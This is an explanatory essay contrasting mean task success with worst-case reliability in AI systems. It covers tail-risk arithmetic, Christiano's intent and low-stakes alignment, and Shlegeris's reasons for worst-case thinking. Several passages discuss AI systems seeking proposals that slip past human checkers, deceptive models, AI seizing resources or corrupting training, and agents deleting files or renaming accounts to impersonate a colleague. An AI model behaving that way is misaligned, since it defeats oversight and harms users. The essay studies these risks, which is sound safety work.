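# Average-case competence versus worst-case reliability in AI safety

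## Average-case competence and worst-case reliability defined

Average-case competence is how well an AI system does on the inputs it typically meets, which developers usually report as a mean success rate. Worst-case reliability is how confident people can be that the system will never, or almost never, fail severely, including on rare or hostile inputs. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, two customer-service programs may each handle 999 of 1,000 requests correctly, a success rate of 99.9%, but on the remaining request one sends a clumsy reply and the other deletes the customer's account. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the work that raises the success rate will also eliminate severe failures like the deleted account.

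The systems discussed here are mostly large language models and agents. Large language models learn from text to produce text. Agents are language models connected to software tools that let them take actions such as issuing a refund, editing a file or querying a database.

Training aims at the average directly. A developer chooses a loss function, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the goal as

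$$\min_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct answer, $h$ the model and $\ell$ the loss. Nobody knows the true distribution of inputs, so in practice the developer minimises the mean over a sample. An input that turns up once in a billion draws will most likely be missing from a sample of a million, and if it does appear it carries a millionth of the weight. Models often cope with inputs they have never met, but nothing in the objective checks that they cope with this one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the usual result: models that behave desirably on average and can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs.

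### What a mean score leaves out

Evaluation also usually measures average performance. The tester runs the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and reports the share it gets right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls mean task success the least informative evidence about reliability, because it hides trajectories, exposure, dependence and severity.

A trajectory is the path the system took to its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The benchmark records a success because the caller was the account holder, but the agent could also change a booking for someone who had guessed the reference.

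Exposure is the amount of use over which the failures occurred. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report each exit from autonomous mode, and Pan and colleagues found that four of these companies would rank differently by total exits than by exits per mile. Dependence means that failures tend to occur together. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure rates overstates the protection from having one copy check another.

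The most important thing accuracy leaves out here is the severity of failures. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that no practitioner would treat as interchangeable, though both have 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

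A simple repair is to weight failures by how bad they are, and Pan and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Rabanser and colleagues add that the severity of agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and some are catastrophic. Tail risk is the part of the expected harm that comes from those rare, severe outcomes. The formula includes tail risk but does not show it separately, so a thousand small losses and one ruinous loss can yield the same $R$. For this reason, they report safety separately from their overall reliability score. If safety were included, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score fairly well.

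### Three meanings of "worst case"

Writers on AI use "worst case" for at least three different quantities.

**The worst possible input.** Here the standard is mathematical: the system must do acceptably on every input in some set. Robey and colleagues write the version common in image recognition as

$$\min_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes to an input that the researcher allows, for instance all changes that shift no pixel of a photograph by more than a small amount. For each photograph the formula takes the most damaging change in $\Delta$, and then it averages over photographs, so even this objective keeps an average on the outside. It also covers nothing beyond $\Delta$. For a language model, to which a user can type anything, it is much less clear what $\Delta$ ought to be.

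Robey and colleagues consider the standard too conservative, since a few rare perturbations can account for much of the difficulty. They propose ignoring a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the allowed perturbations. With $\rho = 0.01$, a model must handle 99% of the allowed changes to each picture. This is reasonable when an error means a misread digit, but not if the ignored 1% includes changes that would lead to disaster.

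Computing the true worst case is usually infeasible, so testers report the **worst input found with a given search effort**. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two such figures alongside the mean: the lowest score over all the adversarial seeds tried (each seed generates one variant of a task), and the mean of the worst fifth of runs. The lowest score found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because trying more seeds can lower it but never raise it. Reports of such figures should therefore state the size of the search.

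In adversarial training, developers use the same kind of search to find inputs on which a model fails, then train the model on them. Wu and Hilton call this the most common remedy for rare bad outputs, but note that training a model against one search method generally protects it only weakly against another.

**The chance of any severe failure over a whole deployment.** This quantity covers every input that every user sends for as long as the system is in service. The building block is the probability of a bad output on one input, which Wu and Hilton define as

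$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $M$ the model and $C$ a test that returns 1 if the output has the bad property. If that probability is far below $1/n$, a test with $n$ random inputs will almost always find no failures at all, and the tester cannot tell a risk of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

Wu and Hilton study models that always give the same output to the same input. Deployed chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one another time. To account for this, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a specified bad behaviour. Its starting point is that evaluation sets are many orders of magnitude smaller than deployments, so a behaviour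 that never occurred in testing may still occur in use. Parulekar and Liu (2026) likewise write in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into eventual certainties.

From here on, worst-case reliability has this third meaning unless otherwise noted. It depends on both how badly the system can fail and how often the triggering inputs will arrive. An input that would break the system adds no risk if nobody will ever send it. The results of adversarial search still matter as evidence about what the system will face, because an input that attackers will discover within a week adds a great deal of risk.

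Claims about the third meaning need more precision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, so a misspelt name and a wiped database both count against a system's reliability. In classical reliability engineering, a claim must include a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system, and the operating conditions and period it covers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the field has settled none of this for language-model agents. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and tools that no designer listed, and the software around it keeps changing.

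People often state reliability in "nines", where three nines means 99.9% success and five nines means 99.999%. The unit over which success is measured matters as much as the number of nines. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would be a quite different target if it were per billion flights or keystrokes.

### Changed conditions

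Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. Even a routine update can cause it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a flight database that returns the departure time first until an update makes it return the airline first and changes the date format. An agent that relies on the order of the fields then reads the wrong one, even though the facts in the database have not changed.

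Parulekar and Liu distinguish incidental shifts in the input distribution from deliberate ones, such as a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Both kinds can make a rare input common. In a deliberate attack, the attacker looks for the one-in-a-billion prompt and then sends it repeatedly. A failure rate measured before release therefore holds only for the distribution of inputs used in the test.

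### Trying to help, and succeeding

A system can fail a person because it made a mistake or because it was never working for that person. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based his definition of alignment on this difference. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He and others now call this property intent alignment.

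Christiano's example of an honest error is an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned by his definition. Knowing H better would prevent the mistake and make the assistant more useful without making it more aligned, because alignment concerns motives and not knowledge or ability.

Suppose a purchasing manager is excellent at the job but secretly paid by a supplier. Deliveries arrive on time, the accounts balance, and on most days the manager's work is as good as an honest colleague's, or better. The problem arises when a large contract is up for award. Training the manager in negotiation or market analysis would not help the employer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as an AI system working "at cross purposes to humanity".

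It is fair to ask whether words like "trying" apply to software, and Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a model is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it does not follow that humans are trying to maximise it.

Intent alignment is not enough for good results, as the apples show. A system also needs capability robustness, which means staying competent at what it is trying to do when conditions change. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, writes that a system with both will not take actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. Capability robustness alone does not make a system safe, since the corrupt purchasing manager who copes well with a change of accounting software has it too.

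A commenter on Hubinger's post disputes that the two properties together ensure good outcomes, giving the example of a well-meaning and able AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Since the researcher's intentions are good but the outcome is a catastrophe, Hubinger's scheme implies that the researcher lacks capability robustness, yet it is hard to say in what sense. The commenter also asks what "performs well" can mean under changed conditions if nobody limits the changes, since no system can perform well under all of them. Both objections have merit. The two terms are useful for sorting failures by cause, but they do not provide a test that a system could pass.

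### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 kinds of customer request, and each scores 90%. Agent A handles 90 kinds correctly every time and always fails on the other ten, which all involve foreign-currency refunds. Agent B can handle all 100 kinds but has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar pair of models, without the numbers, to argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge how far one can rely on a system.

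The company can tell the two agents apart by repeating requests. If it runs each request five times, agent A succeeds on all five attempts for 90 of the 100 kinds of request, while agent B does so for about 59 on average, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by computing $(2p-1)^2$ for each task, where $p$ is the success rate on that task, and averaging over tasks. With enough runs, agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64.

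Agent A's failures can be described in one sentence, so the company can send foreign-currency refunds to a human clerk and let the agent do the rest. No such rule exists for agent B, so the company must either have someone check everything the agent does or accept that one request in ten will go wrong without warning.

Agent B can still be the better choice if wrong answers are easy to spot and undo, because the company can rerun it until it succeeds, whereas rerunning agent A doesn't help. The list of agent A's failures is also complete only for the 100 kinds of request in the test, and agent A might wipe an account when it gets a kind that wasn't tested. Neither consistency nor accuracy measures how severe the failures are.

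Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable as an autonomous system. The difference is that a human reviews the assistant's work before its mistakes have consequences. In terminology that grew out of Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), a setting is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, and high-stakes if one or a few decisions can do severe harm before anyone can correct the system.

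The difference between the two agents would vanish if neither ever failed. A system with 100% accuracy is consistent, and it can claim complete confidence every time and be right. Some people therefore conclude that reliability needs no separate study because capable enough models will have it. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect system but call it "practically vacuous" for existing systems, which remain far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply doesn't settle the matter, because perfection may be unnecessary if rare, severe failures become rarer in step with ordinary ones. Whether they do is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition. The dispute is over whether the progress that raises average scores also brings worst-case reliability, or whether worst-case reliability takes separate, deliberate work.

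## How one rare error can outweigh good average performance

Suppose a company must choose between two systems, each of which will make a million decisions. System A errs once in 1,000 decisions, and each error costs 1 unit. System B errs that way only once in 10,000 decisions, but every decision also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 1,000,000 units. Their expected costs over the million decisions are

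$$\text{A: } 10^6 \times 10^{-3} \times 1 = 1{,}000$$

$$\text{B: } 10^6 \times 10^{-4} \times 1 \; + \; 10^6 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^6 = 1{,}000{,}100$$

A company that compared only success rates would buy B, which is about 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the other system. But B's expected cost is about a thousand times higher.

A rare error can outweigh good average performance because the loss may be very large, the system may have very many chances to cause it, or nobody may be able to undo it.

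### Severity

The catastrophic loss in this example is far larger than it needs to be to make B the worse choice. If the size of that loss is $L$, B's expected loss is $100 + L$, which exceeds A's once $L$ passes 900. A failure 900 times as bad as an ordinary error therefore cancels the benefit of making a tenth as many ordinary errors. If an ordinary error is a mistaken $20 refund, the threshold is $18,000, and an agent with permission to delete customer records could easily do more damage than that.

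Improving B's accuracy barely helps. If its developer eliminated every ordinary error, the expected cost would fall from 1,000,100 to 1,000,000.

### Repetition

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a catastrophe on one decision. The system avoids catastrophe on that decision with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and on $n$ independent decisions with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

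$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1-e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

For system B, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $n$ is a million, so the formula gives about 63%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same two numbers for a chatbot that answers a million queries a day, but approximate the formula by $n\varepsilon = 1$, which is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. About 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, and about 26% would have two or more.

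To keep the chance of any catastrophe to 1%, the developer needs a rate of $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.99^{1/n}$, or about one in 100 million. That is a hundredth of B's rate, and far too low to confirm with a test set of ordinary size.

Real queries are not equally risky. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* accounts for this by multiplying each query's chance of not causing a catastrophe, which gives a total risk of $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. If 100 of the million queries each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none, the total is again about 63%, but the developer now has 100 queries to find and fix.

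Failures may not be independent either. If B's catastrophes always came in groups of ten, the same average rate would mean a 10% chance of any catastrophe, but ten at once when it happened. Whether or not failures are independent, the probability of at least one never exceeds the expected number, a fact Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A rate of one in 100 million therefore keeps the risk of any failure over a million decisions at or below 1%.

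### Errors that compound within a task

The same arithmetic applies within a single long task. If an agent needs $N$ correct steps and gets each right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^N$. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probability of success drops below one half at 69 steps. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made this argument about text itself in 2023. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts his reasoning that if each token (a word or piece of a word) has error probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$.

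More encouragingly, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that, under the same formula, a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent with step accuracy $p$ completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $s = p^H$, so $H = \ln s / \ln p$. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it lengthens the tasks that the agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

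Both readings assume that step errors are independent, and measurements conflict on which way real agents depart from independence. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. The success rate on the 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the success rates on the separate tasks. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, since few tasks in a chain depend on earlier ones and an efficient agent can finish with fewer than 20 calls.

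*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports, from 23,392 runs by ten models, that success falls faster on longer tasks than a constant error rate would predict. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it managed 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in wrong assumptions. Yet the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while a single model starting at 76.3% would have fallen to about 34% at a constant error rate. These data therefore don't establish that errors generally compound faster than a constant rate predicts.

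Whether an error ruins a long task depends largely on whether the agent can correct it. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of turning an uncorrected error into permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about 60% do.

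In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents' own record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures can't show how often agents recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes a likelier pattern in which runs either go fine or go badly off course. If so, mean accuracy per step does little to predict how bad the bad runs will be.

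### Irreversibility

A severe loss is bearable if later gains can make up for it, and most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that they always can. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that this assumption lets a learning agent ignore risk and try every behaviour, because it can recover from any early disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that the usual guarantee in online learning permits any number of costly mistakes, because it requires only that the learner's average shortfall per decision shrink towards zero. They instead require the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a human mentor. They calculate the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether by multiplying its chances of avoiding one at each step, given that none has happened yet.

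The two standards can come far apart. Suppose a learner's chance of catastrophe is 1/2 on its first decision, 1/3 on its second, and $1/(t+1)$ on decision $t$. Over a million decisions the average chance is only about one in 75,000, and it keeps falling. But the chance of getting through all $T$ decisions is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \cdots \times \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}$$

which is about one in a million.

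Some definitions of success compare an agent only with what was still possible after its own mistakes, so they overlook the harm those mistakes did. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of an agent that enters "Hell", where all actions are equivalent. By such a definition, the agent performs optimally from then on. The agent also cannot learn to avoid Hell by experiment, since any untried action might lead there. Plaut and colleagues therefore let it ask a mentor for help, but they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can gradually stop asking only if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

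Even mundane actions can have irreversible effects. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for 81 turns. Restarting the agent from a saved copy would have reset its memory, but it would not have restored the account name or unsent the message. An administrator could fix the name, but nobody can take back what a recipient has already read, which matters much more if the message contains a password.

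### Averages and what samples reveal

B's expected loss of 1,000,100 is an average, and it is reason enough to reject B. An expected loss already accounts for catastrophes if it counts their full harm. The slogan "worst case, not average", which people sometimes use to sum up these points, is therefore mistaken if taken literally. The conflict is between mean accuracy, which counts every error the same, and mean loss, which weights each error by its harm.

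The mean loss a tester observes can also differ from the true mean loss. Suppose the company tries both systems on 10,000 decisions. It will see about ten errors from A and one from B. There is a 99% chance that it will see no catastrophe from B and will estimate B's mean loss at around 0.0001 per decision, when the true figure is about 1. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs during the test and the estimate is 100 or more. The estimates are correct on average over many such tests, but no single test of this size gives an estimate close to the true figure.

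A much larger sample may not reveal rare errors. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that even billions of samples might contain no catastrophe, and the same limit applies to the samples developers use in training.

Small samples can hide which of two models is safer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Because every request was harmful, these percentages don't measure how often the models answer harmfully in ordinary use.

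### Four criteria for choosing a system

Adding a repaired version of B, with a catastrophe rate of one in 100 million, lets us compare criteria that could replace accuracy. We assume that A never causes a catastrophe and that losses add up over the million decisions.

| Criterion | A | B | Repaired B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1,000 | 1,000,100 | 10,100 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 0 | 63% | 1% |
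| Average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | about 1,065 | about 3.5 million | about 200,000 |
| Worst possible loss | 1 million | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |

**Expected loss** is the natural measure for anyone who can put a number on how bad each outcome is. For rare catastrophes, the result depends almost entirely on the catastrophe's probability and severity, which are both hard to know. People may never agree on a number for the severity if the harm is permanent or involves many deaths.

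**A cap on the probability of catastrophe** avoids pricing the harm. It only requires people to define which outcomes count as catastrophic and to choose a limit $\delta$:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one catastrophe}] \le \delta$$

In reinforcement learning, a joint chance constraint caps the probability that a system becomes unsafe at any point in a run. According to Wachi and colleagues, this constraint is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe events instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable limit on this expected number guarantees the cap, but the two are not equivalent. For example, a robot that gets stuck in an unsafe state for 1,000 steps in one run out of 200 has only a 0.5% chance of becoming unsafe in a given run, but averages five unsafe steps per run.

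A cap ignores the size of the loss. Repaired B meets a 1% cap, and a company that then picked the more accurate permitted system would choose B over A, even though B's expected loss is ten times higher. The cap works better as a requirement systems must meet before the company compares their expected losses.

**Conditional value at risk** is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes limiting this average as a way to control tail risk that ordinary expected cost does not offer. The measure reflects the size of losses as well as their probability, but because it is an average, it can still dilute a very rare event. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 adds only 20 to the average of the worst 5%.

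**Strict minimax** ignores probability altogether and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad:

$$\min_{a} \max_{\omega} L(a,\omega)$$

where $a$ is the action, $\omega$ the way things turn out and $L$ the loss. The usual objection is that this forbids every useful action. A's worst possible result is a million errors in a row, which has a probability of one in $10^{3{,}000{,}000}$, and minimax still tells the company to leave A switched off if doing so is harmless. If doing nothing could also end in disaster, no option is acceptable. In the comments on Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), one reader argues that the minimax solution will usually be "unacceptably bad", and that worst-case assumptions typically make problems in machine learning impossible to solve.

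The objection is sound against strict minimax, but it does not apply to a probability cap. A 1% cap permits A and the repaired B and excludes only the original B. The objection does count against requiring the probability of catastrophe to be exactly zero, because hardly any system in open-ended use could meet that requirement. Another commenter suggests judging an action by its regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best available alternative. Under this measure, a disaster that no available action could have prevented does not count against the action taken.

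### Shlegeris's reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often reason as though things will go as badly as possible, even when they would not endorse minimax as a general rule. Shlegeris, a safety researcher, argues that they have several distinct reasons for this and often confuse them.

One reason a rare error can outweigh good average performance is that somebody may be trying to exploit it. Suppose ten clever people check the proposals of an AI system that wants to cause harm. Even if only a tiny share of all possible proposals are harmful, the system is searching for one that the checkers will miss. In this case, Shlegeris thinks researchers have to look for systems they can strongly argue are infallible.

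Things may also go badly without an adversary, because most of the possibilities are bad. Some researchers argue that training has more ways to produce a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. Shlegeris stresses that the training process does not seek out bad models, so if half the models it could find were aligned, it would have a 50% chance of producing an aligned one. When the danger comes from chance, the risk depends on how common the bad cases are, so closing some of the routes to disaster reduces it, even though this would achieve little against an adversary. Shlegeris admits that he has confused the two kinds of risk himself.

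His next two reasons don't depend on expecting the worst. Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper reads every message because they want a solution as general as possible, which will also work in easier conditions. Other researchers want to work where their effort makes the most difference. If the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe follows an S-shaped curve as safety research progresses, extra work helps most when the odds are about even. Optimists should then prepare for scenarios worse than they expect, and pessimists for better ones. A commenter replies that the choice also depends on what everyone else is doing, since a neglected scenario may be the better one to work on.

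Shlegeris uses "Murphyjitsu" to mean eliminating many individually unlikely problems. His example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling a model's training data and corrupts it. He considers this unlikely, but guesses that there are about 100 other scenarios as plausible. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. He also credits Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, with the more general point that people are too optimistic about their plans.

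Each reason calls for a different reply to someone who says a scenario is far-fetched. A researcher worried about an adversary can answer that the adversary will look for such scenarios. A researcher who wants a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and still work on it. Shlegeris reports Mary Phuong's suggestion to separate the question of when to believe things will go badly from that of when to focus on the cases where they do.

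Phuong's distinction identifies a deep difference between the arguments, although a reviewer complained that the post lists verbal responses without finding one. The distinction determines what evidence would change someone's mind. Proof that catastrophes are improbable should persuade a researcher who had predicted one, but it would not by itself refute someone who assumes the worst to find a general solution.

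## Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* describes when good average behaviour would be enough. If no small number of decisions matters much, all that matters is the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Email autocomplete comes close to this, since a bad suggestion wastes a second of the user's time and the developer can train on the suggestions that users reject.

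The condition also requires that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans. If they try, developers must have time to change the systems' behaviour by retraining them before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano wanted to solve a simpler problem first, and he thought that low stakes would separate outer alignment from inner alignment, which is otherwise hard to do. Outer alignment means finding a good objective to train a model on, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained model robustly pursues it. He claimed that when stakes are low, only outer alignment remains a serious problem.

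### The formal goal

Suppose an AI system receives inputs $x[1], \dots, x[T]$ and produces outputs $y[1], \dots, y[T]$. Christiano defines $U[t](y)$ as the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at time $t$ and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step. The constant $\rho$ limits how much any one decision can matter:

$$U[t](y) - U[t](y') \le \rho \quad \text{for all } t, y, y'$$

The latency $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on data from the first of them. With $k = 1$, they can train it on each decision before it makes the next.

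The goal is for total utility to be within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would have achieved, where $O$ means "at most some constant times". The product $\rho k$ is the damage the system can do before retraining. If this damage is small compared with everything at stake, and $T$ is large, the permitted shortfall is a small part of the total.

### Splitting the shortfall into single decisions

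Christiano first divides the total shortfall, or regret, among the decisions that caused it. For $k = 1$, let $y[t]$ be the system's actual output and $y^*[t]$ be the output of an equally capable aligned model. If every decision is aligned, the result is worth $U[1](y^*[1])$. The actual result is worth $U[T](y[T])$.

The values in between link up, because on average

$$U[t+1](y^*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])$$

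Both sides describe the same history, in which the system produces its real outputs up to time $t$ and aligned outputs afterwards. When we add up the gaps between aligned and real outputs, the intermediate terms therefore cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( U[t](y^*[t]) - U[t](y[t]) \Big) = U[1](y^*[1]) - U[T](y[T])$$

For example, suppose three aligned decisions would be worth 100. If the system's actual first decision is followed by two aligned ones, the result is worth 97. If its first two decisions are followed by an aligned one, the result is worth 96, and if it makes all three, the result is worth 90. The gaps of 3, 1 and 6 add up to the total shortfall of 10.

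Each gap includes the delayed effects of its decision. If the second output introduces a software bug that will surface in a year, the second gap includes all the harm from that bug. A developer who could compute $U$ could therefore train the system one decision at a time and still account for long-term effects.

### Why retraining handles changed conditions

Online training means training a system on its decisions while it is in use. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the latest example. Here the loss would be an unbiased estimate of $-U[t](y)$.

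A standard proof shows how the nudges limit the total shortfall. Let $w_t$ be the parameters at time $t$, $w^*$ those of the model we would like to have, $g_t$ the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ the size of each step. After one step, the squared distance to the target is

$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

If the loss $\ell_t$ is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, then $\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(w^*)$ is at most $g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*)$. A large shortfall on one decision therefore produces a large move towards the target, and the system can make only so many large moves before it gets there. Summing over all decisions gives

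$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\ell_t(w_t) - \ell_t(w^*)\big) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}$$

where $D$ is the initial distance to the target and $G$ the largest possible gradient. The best step size is $D/(G\sqrt{T})$, which makes the right-hand side $DG\sqrt{T}$. Since $G$ grows in proportion to $\rho$, this is the $\rho\sqrt{T}$ in Christiano's goal.

The proof holds even if tomorrow's inputs don't resemble today's. In the earlier example, an airline agent misreads a flight database after an update changes the order of the fields. With a latency of ten, it may get ten bookings wrong before the first correction, and perhaps more before it has fully adapted. If no booking matters much, the airline can tolerate those errors.

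Developers also don't have to anticipate tricky cases, because the system trains on whatever cases arise. Since no single decision matters much, they can aim for good performance on average and need only a reasonable amount of data.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the total value at stake is about $\rho T$, so that it grows with the number of decisions, and take the constant in the bound to be 1. The permitted shortfall as a share of that value is then

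$$\frac{\rho k \sqrt{T}}{\rho T} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{T}}$$

| Latency | 10,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions | 100,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $k = 1{,}000$ | 1,000% | 100% | 10% |

This formula provides no guarantee when the percentage is 100% or more. Under the formula, a developer who retrains half as often needs four times as many decisions to reach the same percentage.

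Christiano works through only $k = 1$ and thinks longer latencies are basically the same. For convex losses, latency does less harm than his formula implies. If $k$ copies of the system take turns, each copy has trained on its own last decision before it makes another. Each makes $T/k$ decisions and falls short by at most $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so the total shortfall is at most $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. With a latency of 1,000 and a million decisions, that is about 3% of the value at stake, compared with 100% under his formula.

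Latency is measured in decisions, not hours. If a company retrains its system every night, the latency is about ten if the system makes ten decisions a day, and about a million if it makes a million. Wider deployment can therefore raise the stakes even if the model and the training schedule stay the same.

No reduction in latency helps once $\rho$ approaches the total value at stake. If one decision could destroy all of that value, the bound after 10,000 decisions is $100\rho$ even at $k = 1$, which is 100 times the total at stake. Longer deployment makes this worse, because the bound keeps growing while the value at stake does not.

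### Neural networks don't satisfy the proof

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, so training can get stuck where every small change to them makes the model worse, even though a much better model exists. In that case, it is no longer true that a large shortfall produces a large move towards the target, so the bound that relied on this inequality fails.

Christiano admits that he cannot easily prove a bound for neural networks. He argues that imperfect training hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so a model should be compared with the best one that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this is essentially what the bound needs. In 2021 he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and said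 he would revise his view if evidence contradicted it.

A commenter objected that people deciding whether to use an AI system should compare it with what they would otherwise use, such as human workers. A system could match the best learnable model and still do worse than the people it replaced. This is a good objection to deploying a mediocre system, but it matters less for Christiano's purpose, which was to find out whether alignment adds difficulties beyond the ordinary ones of training.

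The proof also compares the system with one fixed target, whereas Christiano's aligned model improves as the real model does. He believes similar methods can handle a changing target. Researchers could instead compare the system throughout training with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder. He concludes that these technical problems are probably smaller than the problem of finding a good objective.

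### What a good objective requires

Nobody can compute $U$, and the best decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can know, rather than in every possible sequence of events.

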